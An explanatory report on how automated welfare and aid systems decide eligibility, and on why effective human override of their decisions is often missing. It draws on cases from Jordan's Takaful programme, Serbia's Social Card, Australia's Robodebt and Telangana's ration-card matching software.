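# Human override of automated welfare and aid decisions: why it is often missing and how it could be restored

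## What a human override is and where it would act

A human override is the power of a named person to examine one case in an automated welfare or aid system, consider evidence the system did not have, and replace its result. Governments and aid programmes increasingly rely on software to work out who qualifies for cash, food or other support. Many use a social registry, a database of households that officials check to see who is eligible for several programmes at once. The World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025) reports that nearly half of low- and middle-income countries have one, and that these registries help connect over 1 billion people to support.

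Human oversight is a broader and weaker idea than override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, starts its definition of oversight with the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring. An official who samples one file in a hundred and reports the trends to a ministry is doing oversight, but she has no override if she cannot change the result for an individual applicant.

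### One application from start to finish

Suppose Rosa, a widow with two children, asks her municipality for a monthly cash benefit. At registration, a clerk enters her address, household members, housing and work. Some people never get past this step. Adams notes in *Managing the challenges of leveraging technology and data advances* that undocumented migrants are underrepresented in Chile's social registry because they typically have no national identification number. A clerk with the power to accept other proof of identity, or to visit the home, could register them. If no clerk has that power, they are never registered, so they never receive a refusal they could contest.

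The next step is data matching, in which software looks up Rosa's identity number in the tax, land, vehicle and bank records and copies what it finds. The vehicle register still lists a van that she sold for scrap after her husband died. A caseworker could ask Rosa about the match before it counts against her. Adams warns that errors may compound when a model draws on data from several agencies, and they are easiest to catch at this stage.

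The software then applies a rule or computes a score and compares the result with a cut-off, which may be an income limit in a statute, a threshold on a scale, or the number of places the budget covers. A person could intervene by reviewing households close to the cut-off, or by overriding a score that clearly misrepresents a household's circumstances.

Rosa then gets a notice. If it states only that she does not meet the criteria, she can't tell what to dispute, but if it mentions a van, she can find the scrapyard's receipt. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, asks for this kind of detail, namely which factors contributed to the decision and whether data from another organisation influenced it. An official could also delay an adverse decision until Rosa has replied, which matters most for families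 who already depend on the payment.

People approved for benefits may still not receive them. India uses Aadhaar, a biometric identity system, to verify people who collect benefits and food rations. Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) cites work by journalists and researchers on how this has excluded many of them. For a human override to work here, someone at the pay point would need authority to accept another proof of identity.

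The last step is the complaint. It may lead to a fresh review, in which someone decides the case again on its merits and admits new evidence, or it may only send the same records through the same check. A complaint is the only step where Rosa herself can start the override. According to the ICO, spot checks by staff do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person does not start them.

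### What a reviewer can inspect

How far a reviewer can retrace a result depends on the type of automation that produced it. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), Luis Frota, who works on social protection at the International Labour Office, distinguishes between fixed legal rules, statistical scores and machine-learning models.

A rules-based system applies a formula set in law rather than making a prediction. A reviewer can read the statute, check each input and redo the calculation. Sometimes the applicant can too. Portugal's social security portal has calculators that use the same legal formula as the administration, so people can work out their entitlement in advance. Catalonia has a rules-based system for households that cannot pay their energy bills. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes it as deterministic, meaning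 that the same inputs always give the same result. The OECD still counts it as artificial intelligence under its own broad definition, so a reviewer can learn little from the label "AI" about what she will be able to check.

Predictive scoring uses statistical regression on past data to estimate something officials cannot observe directly. The usual example is the proxy means test, which estimates a household's welfare from traits such as housing, assets and family size. The formula is explicit, so a reviewer who has it can see how many points Rosa lost because of the van and can replicate her score. But the reviewer cannot tell from the formula whether Rosa is poor, because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the household. The formula may also be secret. Frota cites Colombia's Sisbén registry, whose parameters for estimating income capacity were confidential.

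A machine-learning model derives its own rules from data, which often makes it more accurate. Frota cites research from Togo and Indonesia in which such models outperformed the older formulas. The model's logic exists only as learned weights. An agency that holds the model can list those weights, and it can rerun Rosa's case without the van to see whether the answer changes. Frota's claim that nobody can technically observe the model's inference parameters is therefore too strong if read literally. But a long list of weights doesn't give Rosa or her caseworker a reason they could dispute.

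In all three types a reviewer with access to the inputs can check those, and a false input spoils the result whatever the method.

### Exclusion and inclusion error

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two directions.

| | The programme pays | The programme refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The household is entitled, or in the intended group** | Correct payment | Exclusion error |
| **The household is neither** | Inclusion error | Correct refusal |

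The row headings use two standards, which can give different results. If the law bases eligibility on a score and Rosa's score doesn't qualify, refusing her is legally correct. But if she is destitute and the programme exists for the destitute, the refusal is still an exclusion error. Much of the argument about automated welfare is between people who apply different standards.

With an imperfect score, a stricter cut-off reduces inclusion error but increases exclusion error, and a looser one does the reverse. An override that works only through complaints will find exclusion errors but almost never inclusion errors, because families have every reason to report being wrongly refused and no reason to report being wrongly paid. This is one reason finance ministries also want automatic checks.

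### Why governments automate

Speed and scale are the most obvious reasons to automate these decisions. The World Bank reports that during Lebanon's economic collapse, the government registered half the population within two months and paid out $205 million to 93,600 households by May 2024. The Bank helped pay for that work and has an interest in its success. Officials with paper files would have struggled to register people that quickly. But Amnesty International found that the same project left out many people in poverty because its criteria were narrow and its registration period was short.

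Manual procedures also exclude people. In Catalonia, protecting a household from an energy cut-off used to require five data exchanges, three consent steps and a manual assessment. The OECD cites an estimate that more than half of eligible households did not get this protection. Now municipal staff upload the energy company's list of customers in arrears, and software collects the data, checks the criteria and fills in the report. Municipalities that once interpreted the law differently now apply the same criteria. The OECD gives no take-up figure for the period after the change.

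Automatic checks also catch improper payments. Brazil's social security institute uses AI to find beneficiaries who have died, a task that many countries do slowly by hand (OECD, 2025, *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries*). But such checks can be wrong. Amnesty International reports that a faulty system in India declared living people dead, and that they had to prove they were alive to get their old-age allowance back.

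Many benefits carry conditions that officials must judge, such as whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work, and the OECD points out that such judgement leaves room for discrimination. It suggests that AI could flag biased decisions, though no ministry in its member countries reports using AI for this. Frota, who is otherwise wary of automation, accepts that digital systems can correct a bureaucratic bias towards people who are literate and well connected. By extension, automation could reduce patronage and bribery, because an official who cannot change a result cannot grant it as a favour or sell it. This is a plausible inference rather than a measured effect, and it overlooks the clerk who enters the data, who may still be able to take bribes.

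The case is serious, and it makes the override harder to design, because anyone who can correct Rosa's result also gains some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

### Four tests of an effective override

An override is effective if it meets four conditions:

1. The case reaches a person.
2. That person can consider evidence from outside the system.
3. He or she can change both the outcome and the record behind it.
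4. Someone answers for the result.

Rosa's file goes to a caseworker, Daniel, whose screen shows a red flag next to "vehicle" and two buttons, one to confirm the refusal and one to send the file back for another match. Rosa brings the scrapyard's receipt. Daniel believes her, but the form has no place for a document. He cannot edit the vehicle register, which belongs to the transport ministry, and another match would only find the van again, so he confirms the refusal. When Rosa asks who refused her, Daniel names the ministry, and the ministry replies that a caseworker confirms every refusal. The process includes a human and Rosa's case reached him, but none of the other conditions for an override is met.

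Serbia's Social Card registry, in use since March 2022, combines data on benefit claimants from government databases and flags cases for review by a social worker. Formally, the registry does not make decisions, but recipients told Amnesty International that social workers kept giving them the same answer: "There is nothing I can do, it's the new system from Belgrade that decided." Some social workers told Amnesty that they had no technical means of overriding a notification. Others were afraid to override one because the ministry could now watch everything they did in the system and might punish them for using discretion. These accounts come from interviews and don't establish how many offices worked this way. They do show that adding an override function to the software would not be enough where social workers fear punishment for using it.

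Regulators' guidance supports most of the list. The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which follows a fully automated decision when the affected person asks for it. For intervention, it says reviewers should have the original data, any new evidence the person supplies, and the authority to change the decision. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, also looks for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising EDPS advice, adds that operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions, which the social workers in Serbia could not do.

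The ICO's list for reviewers covers the decision but not the source record. If Daniel could grant Rosa the benefit but the van stayed in the register, she would be refused again at the next renewal.

Answerability has the least support. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the Dutch regulator that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The OECD leaves open what liability attaches to a decision once an agency has put a human into an automated process. Answerability requires at least a record of who did what, and the ICO asks organisations to document how the human reviewed the decision.

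Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a good result. An official with full powers may still defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it.

### A wrong record, a bad fit and a bad rule

The power an override needs depends on what went wrong. In Rosa's case, the van record was wrong. Bogdan, a Serbian father of four whom Amnesty International interviewed, says his bank record was wrong too. When he tried to renew his family's assistance in March 2023, social workers told him he had too much money in a bank account, 90,000 dinars (about €770). He says he has no account. The office could not give him any information about the account and told him he had to get the paperwork to disprove it himself. To help him, a reviewer would need the power to investigate the entry, disregard it while the question is open, and have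 it corrected at the source.

Now suppose Rosa never sold the van, but it stands in her yard without an engine. Her records are accurate, so a power to correct them would not help. The formula counts the van as a sign of wealth, which a vehicle is for most households but not for hers. The reviewer has to be able to set the score aside on evidence of how the family lives. Serbian social workers used to gather such evidence on field visits, but according to Frota, the registry curtailed their discretion to do so. He reports a similar worry in Australia, where a reform of the national disability scheme matches people's assessments to standard packages of support. Staff and advocates warn that the reform misses needs outside the standard categories.

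A caseworker cannot fix a rule that is itself unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched benefit payments against annual tax data and averaged each person's income over time. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to have earned money while claiming. The department sent out debt notices, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. The method did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. The OECD recounts that a tribunal made adverse findings in some individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Those reviews decided cases correctly but left the rule in place for everyone who had not appealed. Correcting the problem required a body able to suspend the rule, as well as batch correction, which means reopening every case affected by the same fault, whether or not the person had complained.

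If a rule is lawful but unjust, it is up to the ministry or the legislature to change it. A caseworker who ignores a valid rule exceeds her powers, even if her reasons are good, though she may be the first to notice the problem. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the outcomes of human reviews because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system, but this helps only if the results reach someone with the authority to change the rule.

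## Poverty scores and fixed quotas

The formula that counted Rosa's van against her is a proxy means test. Many programmes that use one also have a fixed number of places, so whether a household gets a place depends on other households' scores as well as its own.

### How the formula estimates income

A statistics office first interviews a sample of households in detail. It records what each one earns or spends, along with traits that an official could check later, such as the number of rooms, the age of the car or the schooling of the household head. Analysts then run a regression, which finds the weights that best predict income from those traits across the whole sample:

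log of income per person = b₀ + b₁ × (trait 1) + b₂ × (trait 2) + … + error

The formula estimates the logarithm of income, so each weight acts roughly as a percentage. If the weight on owning a car is 0.10, a car raises a household's estimated income by about 10%.

When a new family applies, the programme has data on the family's traits but not its income. Software estimates the income by multiplying each trait by its weight and adding up the results, leaving out the error term because nobody knows it. The software then ranks applicants by estimated income, and the programme pays everyone below a cut-off, or as many of the poorest as the budget covers.

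The test misjudges some households even when every input is correct, because it leaves out the error term. That term stands for everything that affects a family's income but isn't among the traits, such as a lost job or a brother abroad who sends money. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. Of the families with an estimated income of 100 dinars per person, about two-thirds will really have between 67 and 149 dinars, and the rest will have less or more. A cut-off at 90 dinars excludes all these families, including the ones living on 60.

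The formula also tends to overestimate the incomes of the very poorest families, because regression predictions cluster closer to the average than real incomes do. These are the families the programme is most meant to reach. Checking a family's inputs would not reveal this kind of error.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan launched a cash transfer called Takaful in 2019 with World Bank financing, and has since renamed it the Unified Cash Transfer. The National Aid Fund (NAF), the government's social assistance agency, runs it. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes in detail how the programme treats applicants. It draws on 70 interviews conducted between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people or families who had applied to Takaful, and on 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups. Human Rights Watch also put its findings to the NAF and the World Bank.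 This evidence can show how the process goes wrong but not how often.

The NAF screens applicants in two stages. It first checks their eligibility against the National Unified Registry, which draws on the records of 37 government agencies. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household must not work for the public sector or the military, and the household must be below the official poverty line. Some assets lead to automatic refusal, including a car less than five years old and a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more. Janz and Nimeh (2025) count eleven such filters in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*.

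Because there are more eligible households than places, the NAF then ranks those that remain. It estimates each household's income from 57 indicators, which cover housing, health, education, assets, family size and location. According to Janz and Nimeh, the figure that determines the ranking is

(the higher of estimated income and reported income) ÷ household size

The weights come from a 2017/18 household survey, so after the pandemic the NAF was still judging families by the pre-pandemic link between possessions and income. The official poverty rate had meanwhile risen from 15.7% in 2018 to 24.1% in 2022.

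Using the higher of the two incomes guards against underreporting, but it worked badly with the application form. Applicants told Human Rights Watch that the online form would not accept living expenses above their income. The NAF said it allowed expenses of up to about 20% more than income, and had set the limit because many people declared no income and high expenses. Ten applicants said they had got past the error message by inflating their income or understating their expenses. Because the higher income is used, an inflated entry can hurt a family's ranking but never help it. One of the ten, Ibrahim, had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant and had a wife and four children to support. He entered an income of 300 dinars, which he said was untrue. If the formula had estimated the family's income at 240 dinars, his entry would have raised the figure used to rank them from 40 dinars per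 person to 50.

A different problem is that the NAF counts only Jordanians as household members. Fatima, a Jordanian woman, had an Egyptian husband and four children, and Jordanian law did not let her pass on her citizenship. The family of six had 300 dinars a month, or 50 per person. If the NAF divided that income by one, as its rule implies, it ranked her as a person living alone on 300 dinars, about three times the 2018 poverty line. She reapplied three times after the rule took effect, and the NAF refused her each time. A caseworker with the power to correct records could not have helped her, because the fault was in the rule.

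Cars over five years old don't disqualify a household, but they can lower its chances. Mariam, who lives in a poor village in southern Jordan, told Human Rights Watch that "the car destroyed us". Her family used it to fetch water and sometimes couldn't afford the diesel. They received Takaful in 2021 and lost it in 2022. The NAF replied that about a quarter of its recipients own cars, and that only newer cars and larger businesses exclude a household on their own. An old car could still have lowered Mariam's family's rank to below that of the last household funded. Without the indicators' weights, neither she nor Human Rights Watch could tell whether it did.

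Higher electricity and water use also counts against an applicant. The NAF reasons that richer households consume more. This may well be true on average, but the weight can still be wrong for a family with a draughty flat and an old refrigerator. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 study of Amman in which almost 75% of low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated apartments, which cost more to heat. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity reported using 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, against a median of 300.

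### What applicants could contest

Households left out by the ranking received a message that they were "not among the poorest". The NAF declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing". An applicant could therefore dispute whether she owned a car, but not how much owning one affected her score.

A serious argument for secrecy is that people will game a formula they can read. The best-known example is Colombia's Sisbén registry. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that households suddenly began to bunch just on the eligible side of the threshold when local officials received the scoring algorithm. In Jordan, however, secrecy didn't prevent gaming. An activist in Mariam's village said that he had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his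 name. The villagers did not need to know the weights, because they knew that cars counted. And the manipulation in Colombia involved officials, who can be audited without hiding the formula from applicants.

The NAF accepted corrections and appeals online, by phone and at its branches. It told Human Rights Watch in October 2022 that it had received about 100,000 appeals since January. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, so even if they had all worked only on appeals, each would have had to handle about 934. Many applicants didn't know they could complain. In a 2020 survey by the NAF and UNICEF, 67% of respondents had not heard of the helpline.

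The NAF said it responded to 98% of grievances, but a response can repeat the refusal. Fatima appealed online, and the NAF upheld its decision without telling her why. Atef, another applicant, learned from a local supervisor that the NAF had refused him because the employee sent to visit his home could not find it. When he phoned the agency, someone told him it was too late to appeal. To judge the appeals process, one would need to know how many appeals changed a result.

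Home visits were the closest Takaful came to a human override. If a visitor found that a family who claimed to live in a tent had an apartment, the NAF updated the registry and the software ranked the family again, so the formula still determined the result. The NAF said it would also consider additional support when a visit revealed severe poverty, which is closer to an override. But the visits let staff apply their own stereotypes. One couple said that an interviewer on a video call had asked them to point the camera at "something messy" to show that they were really in need.

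The World Bank replied to Human Rights Watch that Takaful was among the "most redistributive and cost-effective" anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. It said that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people, and that it was working with the NAF to refine the formula. It expected to disclose an evaluation in July 2023. Its defence concerns results across the whole population, so it could be correct even if Mariam and Fatima were wrongly refused. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with universal benefits. Its researcher Hiba Zayadin argued, in a discussion summarised in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, that a technically perfect algorithm would still do harm if it served a flawed policy.

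### What has changed since 2023

Jordan has kept the formula and expanded the programme. In 2023, Human Rights Watch expected it to reach about 120,000 households. The Jordan Times reports that by 2025 it was paying 198,868, including 15,000 added that year. The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) attributes the recent growth to Jordan's loan arrangement with the International Monetary Fund. The number of places therefore depends on negotiations between the government and its lenders, and an appeals officer can only reorder the list.

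Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* reports the latest figures, which the NAF's director, Khitam Al-Shnaikat, gave to a parliamentary committee discussing the 2027 budget. The formula still has 57 indicators, and the NAF now updates its data every month from more than 40 public institutions. Applicants can follow their case online and object to any item in it. This could be a real improvement, although the right to object to an item doesn't by itself let applicants see its weight. A call centre with 14 staff receives about 2,000 calls a day at peak times.

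She also said that the waiting list never exceeds 2,000 families, and that visitors confirm the entitlement of about a third of the households they visit. If both figures are right, the number of places is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, and much now depends on what visitors decide. But a short waiting list doesn't show how many poor families the formula or the visitors have rejected.

The model is less secret than it was, because Janz and Nimeh, who worked with the NAF's data, printed it in an appendix to their paper. This helps researchers more than applicants, who would also need to know which values the NAF had entered for them and whether the weights had changed since the paper came out.

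Jordan's government plans to keep using this method. The Ministry of Planning's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2026) describes a national strategy for 2025–2033 that uses a "national welfare formula" and a new social registry to choose recipients. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that the registry's launch had been delayed from the end of 2025 to June 2026, and that work had begun on temporary arrangements for complaints during the transition.

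### Five households and three places

Suppose a programme has money for three households, and five apply. It ranks them by estimated monthly income per person, poorest first. The registry still lists a car that the Darwish family sold last year, which adds 6 dinars to their estimate.

| Household | Estimate before the correction | Result | Estimate after the correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
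| Awad | 52 | 1st, paid | 52 | 1st, paid |
| Bakri | 58 | 2nd, paid | 58 | 2nd, paid |
| Custodio | 63 | 3rd, paid | 63 | 4th, refused |
| Darwish | 66 | 4th, refused | 60 | 3rd, paid |
| Eid | 81 | 5th, refused | 81 | 5th, refused |

The Darwish family appeals, and a caseworker removes the car from its file. The family moves from fourth to third in the ranking, and the Custodio family loses its place even though nothing in its own file has changed. Under a rule that paid everyone below 65 dinars, the same correction would have added the Darwish family without removing anyone.

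By the programme's own standard, the swap is an improvement, because the place now goes to the household with the lower estimate. The comparison is harder when an override relies on evidence the formula doesn't use. Suppose instead that the car record was correct, but the caseworker visited the Darwish family and found that they spent most of their income on medicine. She has good reason to think they are poorer than their score indicates. But nobody has visited the Custodio family, who may have medical bills of their own. If the caseworker gives the Custodios' place to the Darwish family, she is comparing a family she knows with one she doesn't, rather than comparing two estimates. Because overrides mostly start with complaints, places would also tend to move towards people who know how to complain.

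The programme could avoid removing the Custodio family by telling the Darwish family to wait for the next vacancy. In Jordan that could have taken a long time. Janz and Nimeh report that until summer 2024 the NAF didn't remove households even when their situation had improved substantially. The Darwish family would also go without aid while it waited, even though it had proved the mistake.

The remaining option is to set aside a reserve for successful appeals. Without one, every successful override either displaces another household or makes someone wait. The size of the reserve depends on how many appeals succeed. In 2025, Jordan's programme paid recipients an average of about 92 dinars a month, based on totals in The Jordan Times. If 5% of the 100,000 appeals from 2022 had succeeded, 5,000 more households would have qualified. Paying them for a year at the 2025 average would cost about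 5.5 million dinars, or 2.5% of the programme's annual transfers. The 5% is an assumption, but the calculation suggests that a reserve for individual corrections need not be large compared with the programme.

### Counting the people left out

Critics and defenders of poverty targeting can report very different exclusion errors for the same programme because they disagree about who should have been included. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023) compared the programme's 120,000 places with the around 580,000 households below the poverty line. Even a perfect ranking would have left out about 460,000 of those households, or 79%.

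If the ranking had been imperfect and a quarter of the places had gone to households above the line, the programme would have reached 90,000 poor households and missed 490,000, an exclusion error of 84%. Of those 84 percentage points, 79 come from the budget and only about 5 from the formula. Overriding individual decisions could therefore have brought in at most the 30,000 poor households whose places went to others, because the programme had no places for the other 460,000.

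The published figures for Jordan differ in the same way. The Ministry of Planning says that the Unified Cash Transfer covers over 60% of "the most vulnerable", but reports in the same document that only 42% of the poorest fifth of the population benefited from any social protection programme in 2022. Human Rights Watch cites the International Labour Organization's finding that the country's social assistance schemes reached less than a third of those officially classified as poor. Each figure has a different denominator, so none of them measures the exclusion error caused by the formula alone.

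The best-known critics are Kidd and Athias, whose *Hit and Miss* (2019) used household surveys from many countries to compare who received benefits with who was meant to. They found that programmes aimed at the poor often miss many of the people they are meant for, and that wide coverage reduces exclusion more than a better selection method does. According to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank holds that targeting is among the most cost-effective options for governments with little money. The Bank acknowledges that the method has faults. Its 2022 report called the proxy means test "something of a Rorschach test", since finance ministries tend to see a modern scientific tool where some communities see a black box.

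Comparing the 120,000 households that were paid with the 120,000 that were actually poorest would test the formula separately from the budget. In that comparison, every household wrongly paid means another was wrongly left out. This is a fair way to compare two formulas with the same number of places, but it is little help in judging whether the programme meets the country's needs. Kidd and Athias and Human Rights Watch are mainly concerned with that second question, and they have the stronger argument on it, since a household that goes hungry for lack of places is no better off than one whose score was wrong.

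### More accurate models and harder appeals

Researchers have tried to improve the ranking by replacing household traits with richer data. The most influential study comes from Togo, which had no comprehensive registry of poor households when the pandemic began. In *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, Aiken, Bellue, Karlan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on survey answers and mobile phone records to estimate poverty from phone use. Togo's government used the method to choose recipients of emergency cash.

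The phone model made 4 to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the government's other options, which selected people by where they lived. But it made 9 to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that would have needed a full registry. The result therefore supports using phone data where a government has nothing better and needs to act quickly, but it doesn't show that phone data beats a good proxy means test. In a later study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, Aiken and colleagues (2023) found that phone data identified the poorest households nearly as well as survey measures of consumption and wealth, and that combining the two worked best.

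These gains can make a decision harder to contest. If a record lists a van that Rosa has scrapped, she can show the scrapyard receipt. But if a model gives her a high score because of when she makes calls and how often she tops up her phone credit, every record may be accurate, which leaves her nothing to correct.

In a hypothetical case, an older formula wrongly refuses 100 families, and 30 of them win on appeal, leaving 70 without help. A model that ranks people more accurately wrongly refuses only 80, but its reasons are so hard to dispute that just 5 win, leaving 75 without help, more than under the older formula. No such figures exist for Togo or Jordan, because published evaluations usually compare only the initial rankings. A government choosing between two models would need to know how many errors remain after appeals.

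## Wrong records and the power to correct them

Rosa had once owned the van in her file, but data matching can also attach a stranger's car to a household. The family then has no receipt or old paperwork to explain the record.

### How software decides that two records match

Many databases lack a shared identity number for each person, so agencies match records by comparing names, addresses and dates of birth, which clerks write down in different ways. In a 2024 technical explainer, Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna", who may appear elsewhere as "N Radha Muralee Krishna". A program that accepts only identical names would treat the two spellings as two people.

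Entity resolution is a technique for linking such records. The software first tidies the names, for example by removing punctuation and titles. It then groups records that might match, such as those from the same town, because comparing every record with every other would take too long. Telangana, a state in southern India, had over 380 million records to link, or about 72 quadrillion possible pairs. Within each group, the software gives each pair of records a similarity score and treats the two as one person if the score is above a threshold.

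Real systems use more elaborate scores, but two simple ones show why the threshold is hard to set. One is the number of words that two names share, divided by the number of different words in both names together. The other counts letters and spaces:

score = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other ÷ length of the longer name)

*MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news media, gives "Lalu Prasad" and "Lalu Prasad Yadav", two names for the same politician, as an example of records that software should merge. In Telangana, software wrongly merged the records of two different men, Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali.

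| Names | Same person? | Score by shared words | Score by letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| N Radha Murali Krishna / N Radha Muralee Krishna | Yes | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Lalu Prasad / Lalu Prasad Yadav | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Syed Ali / Syed Hyder Ali | No | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the software scores names by shared words, the politician's two names score the same as the two strangers' names, so any threshold that merges the politician's records also merges the strangers'. If it scores them by letters, a threshold of 0.6 classifies all three pairs correctly. But two different men both called Syed Ali would score 1 under either method, so systems also compare addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names where they have them.

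A higher matching threshold produces fewer false matches, which combine two people's records, but more missed matches, which treat one person as two. When an agency checks whether applicants own cars, a false match can exclude a family that has none, and a missed match lets a car owner collect aid. But when a record supports a claim, a missed match harms the applicant, as when a disabled woman loses her pension because software fails to find her medical certificate. An agency that uses one threshold for every database is therefore likely to set it wrongly for some of them.

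Even a low error rate can produce many wrongful refusals. Suppose a state checks 10 million poor households, of which 2% own a car. The software finds 90% of the owners and wrongly lists 0.5% of the other households as owning a car. It flags 180,000 owners and 49,000 families without a car, so more than a fifth of the flags are mistakes.

A false match can lead directly to a refusal. If the programme excludes car owners and the merged records include another person's vehicle, the software marks the household ineligible. An official who sees only that mark can't tell whether the match was nearly certain or barely above the threshold.

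### Telangana's ration cards

Telangana gives poor families food security cards, usually called ration cards, which let them buy subsidised grain. To qualify, a family must have an annual income below 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) in rural areas or 200,000 rupees (about $2,400) in towns. The family can't own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, and no member can have a regular job. In 2016, the state began checking these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Posidex Technologies had built it for the Hyderabad police.

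Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in Hyderabad with 12 relatives. Her card had entitled the family to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40. The state cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years and rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. Her husband Syed Ali, who was then alive and had cancer, was a rickshaw puller. Samagra Vedika had matched him to Syed Hyder Ali, a car owner.

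Nobody from the department visited the family. The Hans India's *Hyderabad ration card applicants cry foul over rejection* quotes Bee as saying that officials had turned her down "without checking the facts". With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials then agreed that the algorithm had made a mistake, but they refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. According to the investigation, this was also untrue. In January 2024, more than seven years after losing her card, she was still waiting for a new one.

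On paper, Telangana's officials could override the system. They still had to verify applications in person, and could either follow the system's result or give reasons and evidence for departing from it. Requiring reasons is sensible, because an official who grants a card to his cousin should have to explain himself. But an official who agreed with the system didn't have to explain anything. To help Bee, an official would have had to show that her family did not own a car, and for that he needed the vehicle record behind the match.

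Officials may not have been able to see that record. India's state auditor, CAG, found this problem in Telangana's Aasara pensions, which support people who are old, widowed or disabled. Its *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* reports that the officials who approved those pensions could not check applicants against the vehicle, land or voter databases. If ration officials were in the same position, the state was asking them for evidence they could not obtain.

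The state defended its system by arguing that the old one had been worse. Jayesh Ranjan, the head of its information technology department, told the investigators that in-person checks had been "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". The auditor's findings on pensions partly support this. Between April 2018 and March 2021, the state paid about 520 million rupees to 9,108 pensioners whose households owned a car or larger vehicle, according to transport records. In 38 cases, local officials used their own fingerprints to withdraw the pensions of people who had died.

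The auditor's car figure also comes from matching databases, so it could include false matches. The auditor interviewed 480 pensioners and classed 32 as ineligible based on what they said about themselves. The government followed up and confirmed that 15 were ineligible, found 11 eligible based on their latest status, and was still looking into the other six. The numbers are small, but they suggest how much a closer look can change, even when the first finding rests on people's own statements.

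Outsiders couldn't test the software. The state refused to release the source code or data formats because Posidex had "rights over" them. Amnesty International points out that Indian law allows an authority to disclose commercial secrets when the public interest is greater, and that the state gave no sign of having weighed this. Amnesty then spent a year trying to use invented records to test EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based, but gave up because access cost too much.

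Bee needed the car's registration number and the details the software had used to match her husband to the owner. The state could have given her both without revealing how Posidex's product works. She did not need access to the code, though it would help researchers measure how often the software makes mistakes.

### What the field checks found

S Q Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, went to court over the cancellation of about 1.9 million ration cards. The state's High Court dismissed his petition, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that at the hearing in April 2022, the judges told the state it could not cancel cards first and verify afterwards. According to the Lokmat Times, the state maintained that people whose cards had been cancelled had to apply for new ones.

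In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered field checks of every card that the state had cancelled under central government directives from 2016. The court told the state to consider cardholders' submissions without undue delay. It also required the state's most senior civil servant to give a sworn statement about what field checks, if any, were done before the cancellations.

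By July 2022, the latest date for which figures were public when the investigation appeared, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471. The approvals were 7.5% of the processed applications and 0.8% of the cancelled cards, but neither percentage is the true error rate.

The 7.5% covers only people who had applied and received an answer. Families who knew they were entitled had more reason to apply, so the rate among all cancelled cards could be lower. It could also be higher, because the state was checking its own work, and Bee's case shows that officials could admit a mistake and still refuse. The figures therefore don't support the Pulitzer Center's conclusion that "at least" 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected.

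The 0.8% is misleading in a different way, because it counts about 1.7 million cards as correctly cancelled when nobody had finished checking them. Both percentages also depend on eligibility in 2022, and a family eligible then may not have been eligible when it lost its card. The percentages don't isolate the software's mistakes either. According to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*, the state had considered 17 criteria before cancelling cards, so some of the errors probably had other causes.

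A random sample would give a much better estimate. Suppose independent visitors checked 2,000 of the cancelled cards and found that 7.5% of the families should have kept them. The true rate would probably be within about 1.2 percentage points of that.

The Supreme Court had ordered checks on all the cancelled cards, which would have been a batch correction, but only about a quarter of them had led to an application. If the state checked only those, a wrongly cancelled card could be restored only if someone had applied.

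Even winning in court did not bring food immediately. Maher Bee's family had also missed out on food aid because of a car they didn't own, and polio had left her husband unable to drive. In November 2023, the High Court found her and another petitioner eligible. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead* notes that both still had to wait for the state to issue new cards.

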